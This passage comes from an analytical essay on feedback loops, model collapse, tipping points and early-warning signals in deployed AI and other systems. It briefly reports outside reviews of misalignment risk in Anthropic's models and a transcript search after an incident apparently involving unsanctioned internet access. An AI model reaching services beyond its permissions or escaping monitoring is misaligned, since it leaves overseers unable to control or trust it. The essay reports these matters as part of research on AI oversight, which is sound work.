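These findings come from notes on what participants said and from published papers, so they show where practitioners have trouble but not how common each problem is or how many months it adds. Money, staff and agreement could probably reduce most of the obstacles, so these obstacles are less of a threat to the incremental argument than the sample size needed to detect a change in a rare failure. That takes 780,000 cases, which a small organisation cannot collect however much it spends.

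A bigger limitation is that Rao and colleagues confined the NIST work to AI systems and the components that interact with them directly, leaving out wider social and economic indicators. An organisation could solve every problem on their list and still not know how its system was changing the world around it.

### How fast AI itself is changing

New models can change an environment in ways that older ones did not, so the pace of AI development affects how quickly people have to respond. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR judged that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised by a true figure as low as 1.3 times or as high as three times, according to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated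 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026).

The estimate rests partly on an index that combines scores on many tests. Progress on that index was 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Different methods of analysis gave results from 1.1 to 2.9. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the figure falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from other companies. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the speed-up to help from AI. Readers cannot check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

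METR's assessment shows that Anthropic's models may now change more within a fixed response time. If they improve twice as fast, a six-month response spans as much progress as a year did before. At the low end of METR's range, it would span about eight months of progress at the earlier rate, and at the high end, a year and a half. Neither the assessment nor METR's October 2026 review of Anthropic's risk report measures drift in the deployment environment. That drift need not keep pace with test scores, since adoption can be slow while web text changes quickly.

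Faster AI can also speed up monitoring. After finding the January incident, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the search flagged, more than any human team could have read. But AI helps most with noticing and diagnosing problems, and a hospital board or a regulator still has to decide what to do about them. Claude also could not have reviewed transcripts that nobody had included in the search.

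Outsiders may also underestimate the pace. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) notes that someone who looked only at released models could argue that progress had jumped once and otherwise continued at its old speed. The acceleration becomes clear only when unreleased models are included. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) conclude that the abilities most relevant to AI research are also becoming harder to measure, even for evaluators with good access.

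METR's review of part of Anthropic's risk report shows how long an outside check can take. The August 2026 report covers the models Anthropic had on 15 July. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) came out on 20 October, more than three months later. It was based entirely on Anthropic's report, and Anthropic had the right to veto publication, though it removed nothing. The reviewers' best guess was that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models was indeed low, mainly because the models' capabilities were still limited. That safety margin shrinks as models improve, even if outside reviewers haven't finished checking them.

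A second review, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), followed on 5 November, nearly four months after 15 July. METR again agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models had been low, but thought those models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold. At twice the earlier pace, the months between 15 July and the review are equivalent to more than seven months of progress at the old pace.

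## When retraining on a changed world settles and when it does not

Each retrained model can change the data again, so a repair may not end the problem. Comparing how fast harm grows with how fast people respond does not account for this. Over a series of repairs, the model and its environment can settle, or both can drift further with every round. Premise 3 (proportion) depends on which happens, since a small change stays small only if later rounds do not keep enlarging it.

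### A forecast that raises its own target

A video platform predicts how many minutes people will watch each video, and gives videos with high predictions a more prominent place. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, uses this example to separate two influences on watch time. One is the video's quality, which does not depend on the prediction and is therefore a *stable signal*. The other is the prediction itself, because a prominent place brings more viewing. If the platform keeps retraining on the latest watch times, then on average

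$$\text{next model} = a \times \text{stable signal} + b \times \text{current model}$$

The *feedback strength* b is how much of the model's last output returns in the data used for the next retraining. Suppose a video gets one minute of viewing from its quality alone (a = 1 and the signal is 1), and each predicted minute adds half a minute (b = 0.5). Starting from a prediction of zero, repeated retraining gives predictions of 1, 1.5, 1.75 and 1.875 minutes, approaching 2. If the platform predicts 2 minutes, it observes 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 2, so retraining changes nothing.

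In general, with a = 1 and a signal of 1, the resting point is 1/(1 − b):

| Feedback strength b | Resting point | Resting point if b rises by 0.005 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 2.02 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 10.5 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 200 |
| 1 | none | none |

The same small rise in b moves the resting point by 1% in the first row and doubles it in the third. Premise 3 is therefore a good approximation when feedback is weak but a bad one when b is close to 1, where the model also takes longer to settle. At b = 1 the prediction grows by a minute every round and never stops. At b = 1.1 it reaches about 16 minutes after ten rounds and more than 1,100 after fifty. The formula shows when runaway growth begins, but it can't predict where that growth would end, because real viewers would run out of time long before 1,100 minutes.

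### The condition for settling

Perdomo and colleagues gave a general condition in *Performative Prediction*. It uses three quantities. The sensitivity, ε, limits how far the data can move when the model's parameters change by one unit. The smoothness, β, limits how much the slope of the error function can change when the data or the parameters change by one unit. The curvature, γ, measures how sharply the error rises as the parameters move away from their best value. Repeated retraining converges to a single resting point if

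$$\frac{\varepsilon\beta}{\gamma} < 1$$

To see why, suppose two versions of a model have parameters that differ by 8. The data they produce differ by at most 8ε, which changes the slope of the error function by at most 8εβ. The more sharply curved the error function is, the less this moves its lowest point, so after retraining the two versions differ by at most 8εβ/γ. If εβ/γ is one half, the difference falls from 8 to at most 4, then 2, then 1 with successive retrainings. Repeated retraining therefore leads to the same model from every starting point. When the error is the squared difference between prediction and outcome, β equals γ, and in the video example the condition is that b is below 1.

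If the ratio is 1 or more, retraining may or may not converge. Perdomo and colleagues tested this in a simulation with data on 18,357 people from a public credit-scoring dataset. The simulated applicants changed three of their ten recorded features, such as the number of open credit lines, to get a better score, and the lender kept retraining its model. The model settled within a few rounds when applicants reacted weakly, but failed to settle when they reacted strongly. The condition guaranteed convergence only at the lowest sensitivity tested, but retraining also settled at other low values where convergence was not guaranteed.

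The condition also assumes that similar models produce similar data. Decisions with a cutoff can break this assumption. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) gives the example of schools, which often give extra help to students whose predicted chance of graduating falls below a cutoff. Two almost identical models can put the same student on different sides of it.

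In an extreme case, retraining never settles. Suppose an outcome is 1 whenever the forecast is 0.5 or less, and 0 whenever it is higher. A forecast of 0 produces an outcome of 1, so the retrained model forecasts 1, which produces an outcome of 0, and the cycle repeats. This system has no stable point. Moving the forecast from 0.50 to 0.51 reverses the outcome, so premise 3 fails however small the steps between models are.

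### Stable points and best points

Retraining may settle on a model that is not the best one. It settles at a stable point, where the model is the best fit to the data that its own use produces, so its developers have no reason to retrain it. A model is at the best point if no other model would have a lower error when tested on the data that the other model's use would produce. Retraining finds stable points because it takes the latest data as given and ignores how a different model would have changed them.

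*Performative Prediction* illustrates the difference with a biased coin whose bias grows with the forecast. Suppose the coin would land heads 60% of the time without a forecast, a lean of 10 points from an even chance, and each point the forecast is above 50% adds 0.3 points to that lean. If μ is the lean without a forecast (here 10 points) and ε is the strength of the effect (here 0.3), the stable forecast leans by μ/(1 − ε) and the best one by μ/(1 − 2ε).

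With these numbers, the stable forecast is 64.3%, and the coin then lands heads 64.3% of the time. The forecast with the lowest average squared error is 75%, although the coin then lands heads only 67.5% of the time. This forecast exaggerates, but its error is lower (0.225 instead of 0.230) because it makes the coin more lopsided and therefore easier to predict. The forecast with the lowest error is not necessarily the best one for the people it affects. For example, a lender's model could lower its error by making borrowers' defaults more certain.

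Weak feedback keeps the two points close together. Perdomo and colleagues prove that the distance between them is at most proportional to ε, provided the error function is well behaved. When feedback is strong, the stable point can have the highest error of all, as in constructed examples from earlier work cited by Farina and Perdomo.

### A stable point that harms patients

A model can also do serious harm while its measured error looks good. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical medical centre that gives radiotherapy to patients with end-stage cancer. To spare some of them the side effects, the centre builds a model that predicts six-month survival from tumour growth rate, then treats only the patients with the best predicted survival. Patients with fast-growing tumours tend to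 die sooner, so the centre stops treating them. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so these are the patients the treatment was helping.

Hospitals often judge such a model by its AUC, the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen survivor above a randomly chosen patient who died, with ties counting as half. Suppose half the patients have slow-growing tumours, and 70% of them survive six months with or without treatment. Of the patients with fast-growing tumours, 50% survive six months with treatment and 30% without. The AUC is 0.60 while the centre treats everyone, and rises to 0.70 when the centre starts using the model and stops treating patients with fast-growing tumours. The model seems to have improved, but 20 more of every 100 patients with fast-growing tumours now die within six months.

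van Amsterdam and colleagues analyse a single release and do not consider retraining, but in this example retraining would not help. Suppose the centre treats only patients whose predicted survival is above 60%. The first model predicts 50% for fast-growing tumours, so these patients get no radiotherapy and the new records show 30%. The retrained model predicts 30%, the centre again withholds treatment, and the next records show 30% again. The model has reached a stable point, and its predictions now match the records exactly.

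A stable point can also hide medical progress. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes a hypothetical hospital that offers ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body, only to patients with at least a 10% predicted chance of survival. If the model predicts a lower chance for stem-cell transplant patients, none of them receive ECMO. The machines may later improve enough to save many such patients, but the hospital's records would not show it.

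A rising AUC can also be good news. If the cancer centre had previously treated nobody and used the model to start treating patients with good prospects, a rise would mean that those patients were now living longer. To interpret the rise, the centre has to know whom it treated before, whom it treats now and whether the predicted outcome is good or bad. van Amsterdam and colleagues also prove that if a model's probabilities are accurate both before and after release, using it has made no difference to outcomes, either because doctors treat everyone as before or because they have changed treatment only where it has no effect. Unchanged accuracy after release could therefore mean that the model was useless, though a hospital might take it as a success.

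These proofs cover a simple setting in which the model uses one yes-or-no feature and doctors previously treated either everyone or no one. In the paper's preprint, van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2023) recommend a trial that randomly gives some caregivers access to the model and compares their patients' outcomes with those of other caregivers' patients. Such a trial would reveal the harm in the radiotherapy example, which retraining and accuracy checks would both miss.

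### Controlling strong feedback

Hardt's results are more favourable to the incremental argument. Developers often add a penalty for large predictions, called regularisation, usually to stop a model from fitting noise. Hardt shows that the penalty can also control feedback. If s is the stable signal, f_t the model after t rounds and δ the strength of the penalty, then

$$f_{t+1} = \frac{a\,s + b\,f_t}{1+\delta}, \qquad \text{resting point} = \frac{a\,s}{1+\delta-b}$$

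For positive feedback, retraining settles whenever δ is greater than b − 1. Developers choose δ, so they can make retraining settle however strong the feedback is. At b = 1.5, the predictions for the video in the earlier example would grow without limit if δ were 0, but with δ = 1 they settle at 2 minutes. Earlier theory mostly covered models that influence their data weakly, while this result requires only some stable signal, however faint.

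However, the size of the predictions now depends on the penalty. With δ = 3, the prediction for the same video settles at 0.4 minutes instead of 2. The prediction for a video of twice the quality settles at 0.8 instead of 4, so their order stays the same. A platform may need only that order to decide which video to show first, but a hospital that treats patients above a 30% risk needs the actual number.

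Even the ranking of items can be wrong if feedback is stronger for some than for others. Without a penalty, a video with a signal of 1 and b = 0.9 settles at 10 minutes, while one with a signal of 2 and b = 0.5 settles at 4. A penalty of δ = 1 restores the correct order, with the videos settling at 0.91 and 1.33 minutes.

Hardt also shows how to measure the feedback without waiting for the model to settle. If there is no penalty, each change in the model is b times the previous change, so dividing a change by the one before it gives b. Suppose the first two updates take the prediction from 0 to 1 and then to 1.9. The changes are 1 and 0.9, so b is 0.9, and the platform can work out that the resting point is 10 while its prediction is still below 2. A tool like this could let people predict where a gradual change will end soon after it begins.

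But the calculation assumes that b and the stable signal stay the same between updates. Suppose viewers become slightly keener on this kind of video for reasons unrelated to the prediction, and the signal rises from 1 to 1.1 before the second update. The prediction then goes from 0 to 1 to 2. Both changes are 1, so the platform calculates b = 1 and concludes that there is no resting point. In fact, b is still 0.9 and the resting point is 11.

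A change in b can mislead even more. If the prediction is 8 and b is 0.9, the next prediction is 8.2. If b then rises to 0.91, the next is 8.462. Dividing the second change by the first gives 1.31, which would look like explosive feedback. The error is large because the change in b multiplies the whole prediction, while the ratio depends only on the small differences between predictions. Hardt proves that the ratio no longer isolates b in such cases unless one knows more about how the signal and the feedback change. Outside drift is common, so a platform would have to estimate it separately first.

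Even in a changing world, retraining makes two models with different starting points more and more alike as long as b stays clearly below 1 + δ, so the effects of an early mistake fade. The models may never settle, because the point they are converging toward also moves.

Farina and Perdomo get a stronger guarantee by letting the developer keep every model produced along the way and pick one at random for each decision, instead of requiring one final model. They prove that this mixture becomes stable for any response by the population, including sudden jumps at a cutoff, if the models come from a no-regret algorithm. Such an algorithm's average error over time is almost as low as that of the best single model in hindsight. Common methods such as gradient descent qualify when developers set them up suitably. For a single model, by contrast, Farina and Perdomo cite a 2026 result that finding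 a stable point above Perdomo's threshold belongs to a class of problems with no known efficient general method.

In the example where the outcome flips at one half, the remedy is to retrain on all the data so far instead of only the latest outcome. Starting from a forecast of 0, the model then forecasts 1, 1/2, 2/3, 1/2, 3/5 and 1/2, and approaches one half. No fixed forecast would do better on average, so the developer has no reason to change the method. But the outcome keeps switching between 1 and 0. If it were the price of bread, the forecasters could be satisfied with their method while everyone else faced prices that never settled.

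### Several systems predicting the same thing

Many environments contain more than one AI system. In *Multi-agent Performative Prediction*, Piliouras and Yu (2022) study several systems that predict the same outcome and all influence it, such as hedge funds whose trades move the prices they forecast. In their model the feedback is negative, so higher predictions push the outcome down. Similarly, a navigation app can fill a road with cars by predicting that it will be clear.

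In the earlier recursion, whether retraining settles can depend on the number of systems. If identical systems each have b = −0.2, one alone settles almost at once. Four together have a total of −0.8 and still settle, though they overshoot in alternate directions first. With five, the predictions alternate between 1 and 0 forever, and with six the swings keep growing. Each system's correction is sensible on its own, but with five or more the combined correction is too large because they all correct the same error at the same time.

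Moving more slowly can prevent this. If every system moves only a fraction r of the way to its new target at each step, and L is the size of their total influence, the recursion settles when

$$r\,(1+L) < 2$$

Six systems (L = 1.2) settle if they move less than 91% of the way at each retraining, but seventy systems (L = 14) must move less than 13% of the way.

Piliouras and Yu prove two results for a more realistic learning rule, in which each system gradually shifts weight between the features it uses. First, under some technical conditions, systems with fixed influence converge to the stable point if they learn slowly enough. Second, for any fixed learning speed shared by systems with two features, there is a level of total influence above which their behaviour can become chaotic. Chaotic here means that there is an infinite set of starting points such that the paths from any two of them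 repeatedly come extremely close together and then separate.

In the simulation, the share of weight on the first of two features has a stable value of 0.7. With a total influence of 14 and a learning rate of 0.05, this share starts at 0.20 and then goes to 1.00, 0.84, 0.39, 0.98 and 0.47, with no sign of settling. At a learning rate of 0.01, the same equation gives 0.53, 0.65, 0.68 and 0.69, approaching the stable value. A calculation near the stable point suggests that the share would also settle at the faster rate if the total influence were below about 8.5.

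Whether drift is slow enough therefore depends on how many systems are in use and how much influence each one has. A developer could test a trading model, find that it settles and keep its learning rate unchanged for years, while new competitors pushed the market past the point where retraining settles. Developers might not foresee this, because each knows its own learning rate but probably not the total influence of all the systems.

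When positive feedback is strong, learning in smaller steps slows the growth in predictions but does not stop it. If the video platform moved only a tenth of the way to its new target each time, predictions at b = 1.1 would still grow without limit. The extra time would help with premise 2 (speed), but the platform would still need a penalty or some other change to stop the growth.

Farina and Perdomo describe an older condition for several systems that also gets harder to meet as the number of systems grows. It requires the square root of the sum of the systems' squared εβ/γ ratios to be below 1. If every system has a ratio of 0.3, eleven systems pass and twelve fail. Farina and Perdomo's own result has no such limit, provided every system uses a no-regret algorithm. This is consistent with Piliouras and Yu's chaos result, because their systems keep a constant learning rate, while standard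 no-regret methods take smaller steps over time. The guarantee also applies to the average over the whole history, so the models in use at any given time may still be changing.

### Training on AI-generated text

Language models face a version of the same problem when they train on text that earlier models wrote. In the worst case, called *model collapse*, each generation performs worse than the one before until the model becomes useless. Wu, Zhou and Su (2026), in *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?*, summarise the main findings for a single model. The model collapses severely if its own output completely replaces the real data in each round, but theory shows that many learning methods can avoid collapse if every round also includes enough real data.

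Sampling explains much of the loss. If a phrase appears in one of every 1,000 sentences, and a model writes 1,000 sentences to train its successor, there is a 37% chance that none of them contains the phrase. A successor trained only on those sentences may never use the phrase, and later models trained only on the successor's output then can't learn it. Rare material tends to disappear first, so a test of common tasks could miss the early stages of the loss.

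Hardt's recursion explains why keeping real data helps. If a share λ of the training text comes from the current model and the rest from people, then a = 1 − λ and b = λ. For any λ below 1, meaning some human text remains, the resting point is a/(1 − b) = 1 times the human signal. Even with 90% synthetic text, each round removes a tenth of the remaining gap between the model and human writing, so about a third of the original gap is left after ten rounds. In the video example, strong feedback inflated the predictions because it added to the signal. Here synthetic text replaces human text, so feedback slows the model's return to the signal without moving the resting point.

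The gap can still close if the share of human text shrinks over time, as long as it doesn't shrink too quickly. If the share is 50% in the first round and halves in every later one, 29% of the original gap remains forever. Hardt also analyses developers who never discard old data and add the same mix of human and synthetic text each round. Their models still converge, but much more slowly. If 10% of each addition is human text, halving the gap takes roughly a thousand times as many rounds. Keeping old data protects a model from collapse but also preserves old errors. These calculations assume unlimited samples, so they leave out the loss of rare phrases.

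Wu and colleagues do allow for limited samples, and they extend the theory from one model to networks of models that learn from each other. They define collapse as a model's error eventually becoming unboundedly larger than it would be with the same amount of real data. They call a source, such as a collection of human text or a frozen model, stable if it never retrains on other models' output. Their main result is that a model collapses exactly when it receives data, directly or through other models, from a model that no stable source's data reaches.

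Real data is therefore not always enough. In one of their examples, three models train only on each other's output, and a fourth trains on real data plus the output of one of the three. The fourth model collapses too, even if most of its data is real, because the isolated group's errors grow without limit and so does any fixed fraction of them. This may take a long time to matter, though. If the isolated group's squared error grows by one unit per round, it reaches 1,000 after 1,000 rounds, while a model that takes a tenth of its data from the group inherits a squared error of only about 10.

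A network can also change from safe to unsafe because of one new link. Wu and colleagues describe five models, the first of which is frozen and helps to train the other four, and none of them collapses. If the first model then starts learning from the second, those two form a loop with no stable source, and all five eventually collapse, including one that also trains on real data. Premise 3 clearly fails here in the long run, since one developer's decision about one source of data makes every model in the network collapse. More encouragingly, the theory also shows that a model trained entirely on synthetic text does not collapse if all of that text traces back to stable sources.

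These results describe what happens after an unlimited number of rounds. They assume that all the models are trained to learn the same thing and that each link keeps supplying at least a fixed share of the data. Real developers filter their data, change their methods and release a limited number of generations, so the theory does not predict when, or whether, a particular chatbot would collapse. Developers who train on large web crawls also get plenty of human text. If they used English pages unfiltered, Visokay and colleagues' estimate for August 2026 would put λ at about 0.33, far from 1.

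That figure counts only AI-written pages. It probably understates the feedback, because people also pick up words and habits from AI. If a fifth of what people write followed the current model, b would be 0.33 + 0.67 × 0.2, or about 0.46, and retraining would still settle.

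## Sudden changes produced by gradual ones, and whether warnings come first

A feedback strength of 0.46 is well below 1, the value at which retraining stops settling. But feedback can grow slowly, and a system that has coped with many small increases may not cope with the next one, as with the pipe coating in the water supply example. This is called a *threshold effect*, a large change in behaviour set off by a small change in conditions. Where one exists, years of small steps with small effects are no evidence that the next step will be harmless.

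This is a serious objection to premise 3 (proportion), but it has a good reply. Many systems behave differently as they approach a threshold, for instance by recovering more slowly from disturbances. If monitoring could detect these *early-warning signals*, people would learn that a threshold was near without knowing where it was. How much this helps depends on what causes the system to cross the threshold.

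### Three routes to a sudden change

A gradual change can have a sudden effect when it crosses a critical value. The coating on the pipes held when the salt was 58 milligrams above its original level and failed at 60, and would have failed at 60 however slowly the salt had risen. For deployed AI, the critical value might be the total influence at which several systems' predictions become chaotic.

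A random shock can also cause a sudden change. Suppose the salt is 50 milligrams above its original level when a truck full of road salt overturns beside the reservoir and adds another 15 milligrams for a few days. The coating breaks up, and it does not grow back when the salt falls again. Without the accident, the town would have had five more weeks before the coating broke up.

Finally, conditions can change faster than the system can adapt. Suppose a coating adapts to saltier water as long as the salt rises by no more than 3 milligrams a week. It would survive a rise of 2 milligrams a week indefinitely, but a rise of 5 would destroy it, even though no particular amount of salt is enough to do so by itself. *Tipping points in open systems* (Ashwin, Wieczorek and colleagues, 2011) drew attention to this cause of sudden change at a time when critical values and random shocks were already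 familiar causes. The paper's simple model of the global climate could change suddenly in all three ways.

Slow drift prevents only the sudden changes that speed causes. Conditions can still reach a critical value, and slow drift can leave more time for a shock to arrive. At 2 milligrams a week, the town's water spends five weeks between 50 and 60 milligrams, where a 10-milligram spill would be enough to ruin the pipes. At 1 milligram a week, it spends ten weeks there. If the chance of such a spill is 2% each week, the slower rise increases the chance of one during this period from 10% to 18%. The slower rise is still better for the town because the period starts 25 weeks later.

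### How slower recovery can give warning

In Hardt's recursion, slow recovery from a disturbance could serve as a warning. Suppose an outside event pushes a model's prediction 10 minutes above its resting point, and each round of retraining keeps a share b of that deviation. At b = 0.5, the deviation falls to 5 minutes and then 2.5, but at b = 0.99 it falls only to 9.9 and then about 9.8. Researchers call this slower recovery as b approaches 1 *critical slowing down*.

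If new shocks keep arriving, the remaining effects of old ones add up. If the shocks are independent and have a variance of 1, the variance of the prediction is 1/(1 − b²). The correlation between successive predictions, called the autocorrelation, equals b, so they become more alike as b rises.

| Feedback strength b (also the autocorrelation) | Rounds needed to shrink a disturbance to a tenth | Variance under unit shocks |
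|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3 | 1.3 |
| 0.9 | 22 | 5.3 |
| 0.99 | 229 | 50 |

A monitoring team could watch for rising variance or autocorrelation without understanding what causes the feedback. It also would not need to disturb the system, because ordinary outside events already do.

These signs can be hard to detect because they develop over rounds of feedback, and there may not be many rounds. If the true autocorrelation is b, the standard error of an estimate from n rounds is about √((1 − b²)/n). For b = 0.5 and ten rounds, that is 0.27, so an estimate anywhere between 0 and 1 would be unsurprising. Short records also tend to bias the estimate downward, so a system near its threshold can look safe.

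Telling an autocorrelation of 0.5 from one of 0.9 takes about 46 rounds at each value, with the significance level and power used earlier for failure rates. A recommendation system that retrains every hour completes 46 rounds in two days. A hospital model that retrains monthly needs nearly four years, and a language model with one new generation a year needs 46 years. Measuring the outputs more often between rounds would not help much, because the autocorrelation measures how much of a disturbance survives from one round to the next.

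*Effect of rate of change of parameter on early warning signals* (Pavithran and Sujith, 2021) shows how well the method can work when data is plentiful. The researchers blew air through a metre-long duct containing an electrically heated wire mesh. When the heating power reaches about 600 watts, the air in the duct suddenly starts to oscillate violently, which is a dangerous fault in rocket engines and gas turbines. A sensor recorded the pressure 10,000 times a second while the researchers raised the voltage at various speeds. The autocorrelation rose well before the oscillations began, but the variance rose only at about the time they began. Slower increases in voltage left more time to react after the warning, which favours the incremental argument.

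Machines with automatic controls can also show warning signs. In *Early warning signals for loss of control* (2025), van Beers, Scheffer and colleagues flew a drone 247 times, with its propellers either undamaged or missing 10% or 15% of a blade. The drone consistently lost control at around 30% damage, and occasionally at 15% in difficult conditions. At 10% it still flew almost normally, but the autocorrelation of its rotor speeds had already risen.

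The signal was weak at first. A reading from a drone with 10% damage was higher than one from an undamaged drone 59% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. At 15% damage, this rose to 76%. The readings also did not show how far away the threshold was or what was causing the trouble. They could be interpreted only by comparison with readings from normal flights, so without a record of the undamaged drone, a high autocorrelation might have passed for normal.

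### The record in other fields

The idea of a general warning sign became widely known through ecology and climate science. Marten Scheffer and colleagues argued in *Early-warning signals for critical transitions* (2009) that very different systems should show similar statistical patterns before a sudden change. Boettiger, Ross and Hastings (2013), in *Early warning signals*, review the experiments that followed. Yeast populations recovered more slowly from disturbances when researchers thinned them to near the density at which they collapse. Cyanobacteria also recovered more slowly under increasing light stress. In a larger test, researchers added predatory fish to a lake until its food web changed abruptly. They found warning signs before the change by comparing the lake with an undisturbed one nearby.

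In all these experiments, researchers knew or strongly suspected that a threshold existed, and they pushed the system towards it gradually. Warnings are less reliable in other cases. Boettiger and colleagues describe a simulated food chain whose top predator dies out after a small increase in environmental variability, with no earlier change in the variance of its numbers. In another model, the variance of a prey population falls before the population collapses. Some systems also slow down and then change smoothly, so a warning would be a false alarm. Pavithran and Sujith cite a study that found no slowing down before epileptic seizures.

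Boettiger and Hastings (2012), in *Quantifying Limits to Detection of Early Warning for Critical Transitions*, complain that researchers rarely report how often their indicators give false alarms or miss real transitions. In their own tests, common indicators had high error rates even under favourable assumptions. They also say that the usual signals should not be expected when a large disturbance, a chance fluctuation or a rapid change in conditions causes the transition. Slow drift can therefore protect against change that is too fast to monitor and correct, and early-warning signals can help detect a gradual approach to a critical value. Neither gives much protection against a random shock, though a system that is recovering slowly from small disturbances is probably also easier for a shock to push into a different state.

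Historical examples can make the signals look more reliable than they are. *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy* (Boettiger and Hastings, 2012) reports simulations of animal populations that die out if their numbers fall below a certain level. Conditions never got worse, so there was no approaching threshold to detect. Even so, 266 populations collapsed by chance, and many of these showed rising variance or autocorrelation just beforehand. A population can only collapse by chance if it suffers several losses in quick succession, and a run of losses looks like slow recovery. Someone who studied only the collapsed populations would conclude that the indicators had worked. Similarly, finding such a pattern before a past market crash would not show that it predicts crashes.

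A real signal can also be hard to see if people measure the wrong thing. *Early Warning Signals Can Vanish or Amplify* (Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen, 2026) analyses systems with many dimensions, only one of which leads to the threshold. If the measured quantity mixes that dimension with stable ones, ordinary fluctuations in the stable ones can hide the signal until the threshold is very close.

Suppose a team measures the recursion's prediction plus unrelated noise with a variance of 100. As b rises from 0.5 to 0.9, the variance of the prediction roughly quadruples, but the variance of the measured total rises only from 101 to 105. At b = 0.99 it reaches 150, which the team might notice, but by then a further rise of 0.01 would remove the resting point. Web text has many dimensions, and nobody knows which of them, if any, leads to a threshold, so a steady average for sentiment or style is weak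 evidence of safety.

The warning can be even shorter when one system drives another. Ashwin, Bastiaansen and colleagues (2025), in *Early warning skill, extrapolation and tipping for accelerating cascades*, model a slow system that drives a faster one. Once the slow system crosses its threshold, it changes the faster system's conditions much more quickly than before. The warning time for the faster system is then typically limited to the time the slow one takes to tip, even if the original pressure built up over far longer.

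Proverbio, Weinans and colleagues (2026) tested these methods on honey bees in *Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings*. They first simulated colonies in which the death rate of foraging bees rises slowly until the colony collapses. Warning signals appeared only after about 1,600 days of data, and a single year of data gave no lasting significant signal at any sampling frequency. But mites and the viruses they carry can destroy a real colony within one or two years.

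The researchers then analysed temperature records from ten hives in northern Italy. Five had heavy mite infestations and collapsed, while the other five were treated and survived. An indicator that separated the two groups perfectly would have an AUC of 1, and random guessing would average 0.5. In daily data, the variance scored 0.32 and the autocorrelation 0.48. In readings taken every 20 minutes, they scored 0.53 and 0.38. The best indicator was a falling average temperature, with an AUC of 0.66, but with only five hives in each group, chance would produce a score that high about one time in five. Proverbio and colleagues think even an imperfect alarm could be useful to beekeepers if it came a month early. Theory predicts a warning before the kind of threshold these colonies were approaching, but the sensors in the hives did not provide a dependable one.

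### Tipping points in groups of AI agents

Researchers have measured thresholds in groups of AI agents. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) had language models play a naming game. In each round, two randomly chosen agents each picked a name from a list without consulting the other. Both gained 100 points if the names matched and lost 50 if they didn't. The agents remembered only their last few rounds and did not know that they belonged to a larger group, yet groups of 24 soon agreed on a single name.

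The researchers then tested how firmly a group held to its choice. They started with complete agreement on one of two names and added committed agents that always used the other. Most of the group kept its original name when the share of committed agents was below a critical level, but the whole group switched when the share reached that level. Someone who added committed agents one at a time would see little change until the last one needed to reach that level, which is how premise 3 fails.

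The critical share of committed agents depended on the model and on which name the group started with, ranging from 2% (one agent in a group of 48) to 67%. Groups running one version of Meta's Llama language model abandoned one of the names without any committed agents. Comparable experiments with people have found a critical share of 25%.

Tests of single agents would not have revealed these differences. Agents with no memory of earlier rounds often chose between the two names about equally, and a preference appeared only after they had interacted. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2025) notes that some risks may arise only in groups of a particular size, so a small pilot could miss them. Group size can itself cross a critical value. *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* (2026) summarises work by De Marzo and colleagues in which agents that saw the whole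 group's opinions could reach a consensus only below a certain group size. The limit was about 50 agents for an older Llama model and at least about 1,000 for more capable models.

Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, question what the naming game shows, because language models may have read about the game during training and could be reproducing known results. The *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025) points to the groups' shared preferences for particular names, which appeared even when individual agents started out unbiased. For monitoring, a group's sudden switch matters even if its members switched because they had read about switching. But if the models are reproducing a famous experiment, there is less reason to expect the same behaviour in unfamiliar situations.

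Later studies used much larger groups. Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect tipping*, found that the critical share varies with size in smaller groups but settles at a fixed value in large ones. The share can also depend heavily on the direction of the change. In simulated groups based on a DeepSeek model, a committed 3% of members could replace one word with another, while the reverse change needed more than 63%.

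The critical share also depends on where the committed agents are in the network. In *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026) used an earlier study's records of how four language models choose in every possible memory state to simulate networks of up to 100,000 agents. They measured critical shares in networks of 10,000. In the most unequal network, where a few agents had far more contacts than the rest, the median critical share was 3% when the committed agents held the best-connected positions, 16% when they were placed at random and 35% when they had the fewest contacts. For most of the models, networks were easier to tip than groups in which anyone could meet anyone, so earlier experiments may have overstated how secure conventions are.

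People do not need to wait for warning signals if they can work out in advance where a threshold lies, and one simulation study offers some hope that they can. Baumann and Starnini (2026), in *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents*, simulated 1,000 agents that decide whether to share a political post after learning how many of their contacts have shared it. On one sparse network, a post about gun rights spread from about 1.6% of the agents to 73%. The researchers had separately asked single agents what they would do in each situation, 200 times per situation. From these answers alone, they could closely predict how far each post would spread and how many initial sharers it needed to spread widely.

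The predictions failed when the researchers ignored how many contacts each agent had. An agent with 10 contacts almost never shared a post that 2 of them had shared. If an agent had 100 contacts and 20 of them had shared the post, the probability that it would share the post too was between 20% and 94%, depending on the post. When the researchers averaged over such differences, they predicted that almost any number of initial sharers would set off a large cascade in a network with a few very well-connected agents. In the full simulation, a large cascade started only when between about 6% and 15% of agents were initial sharers.

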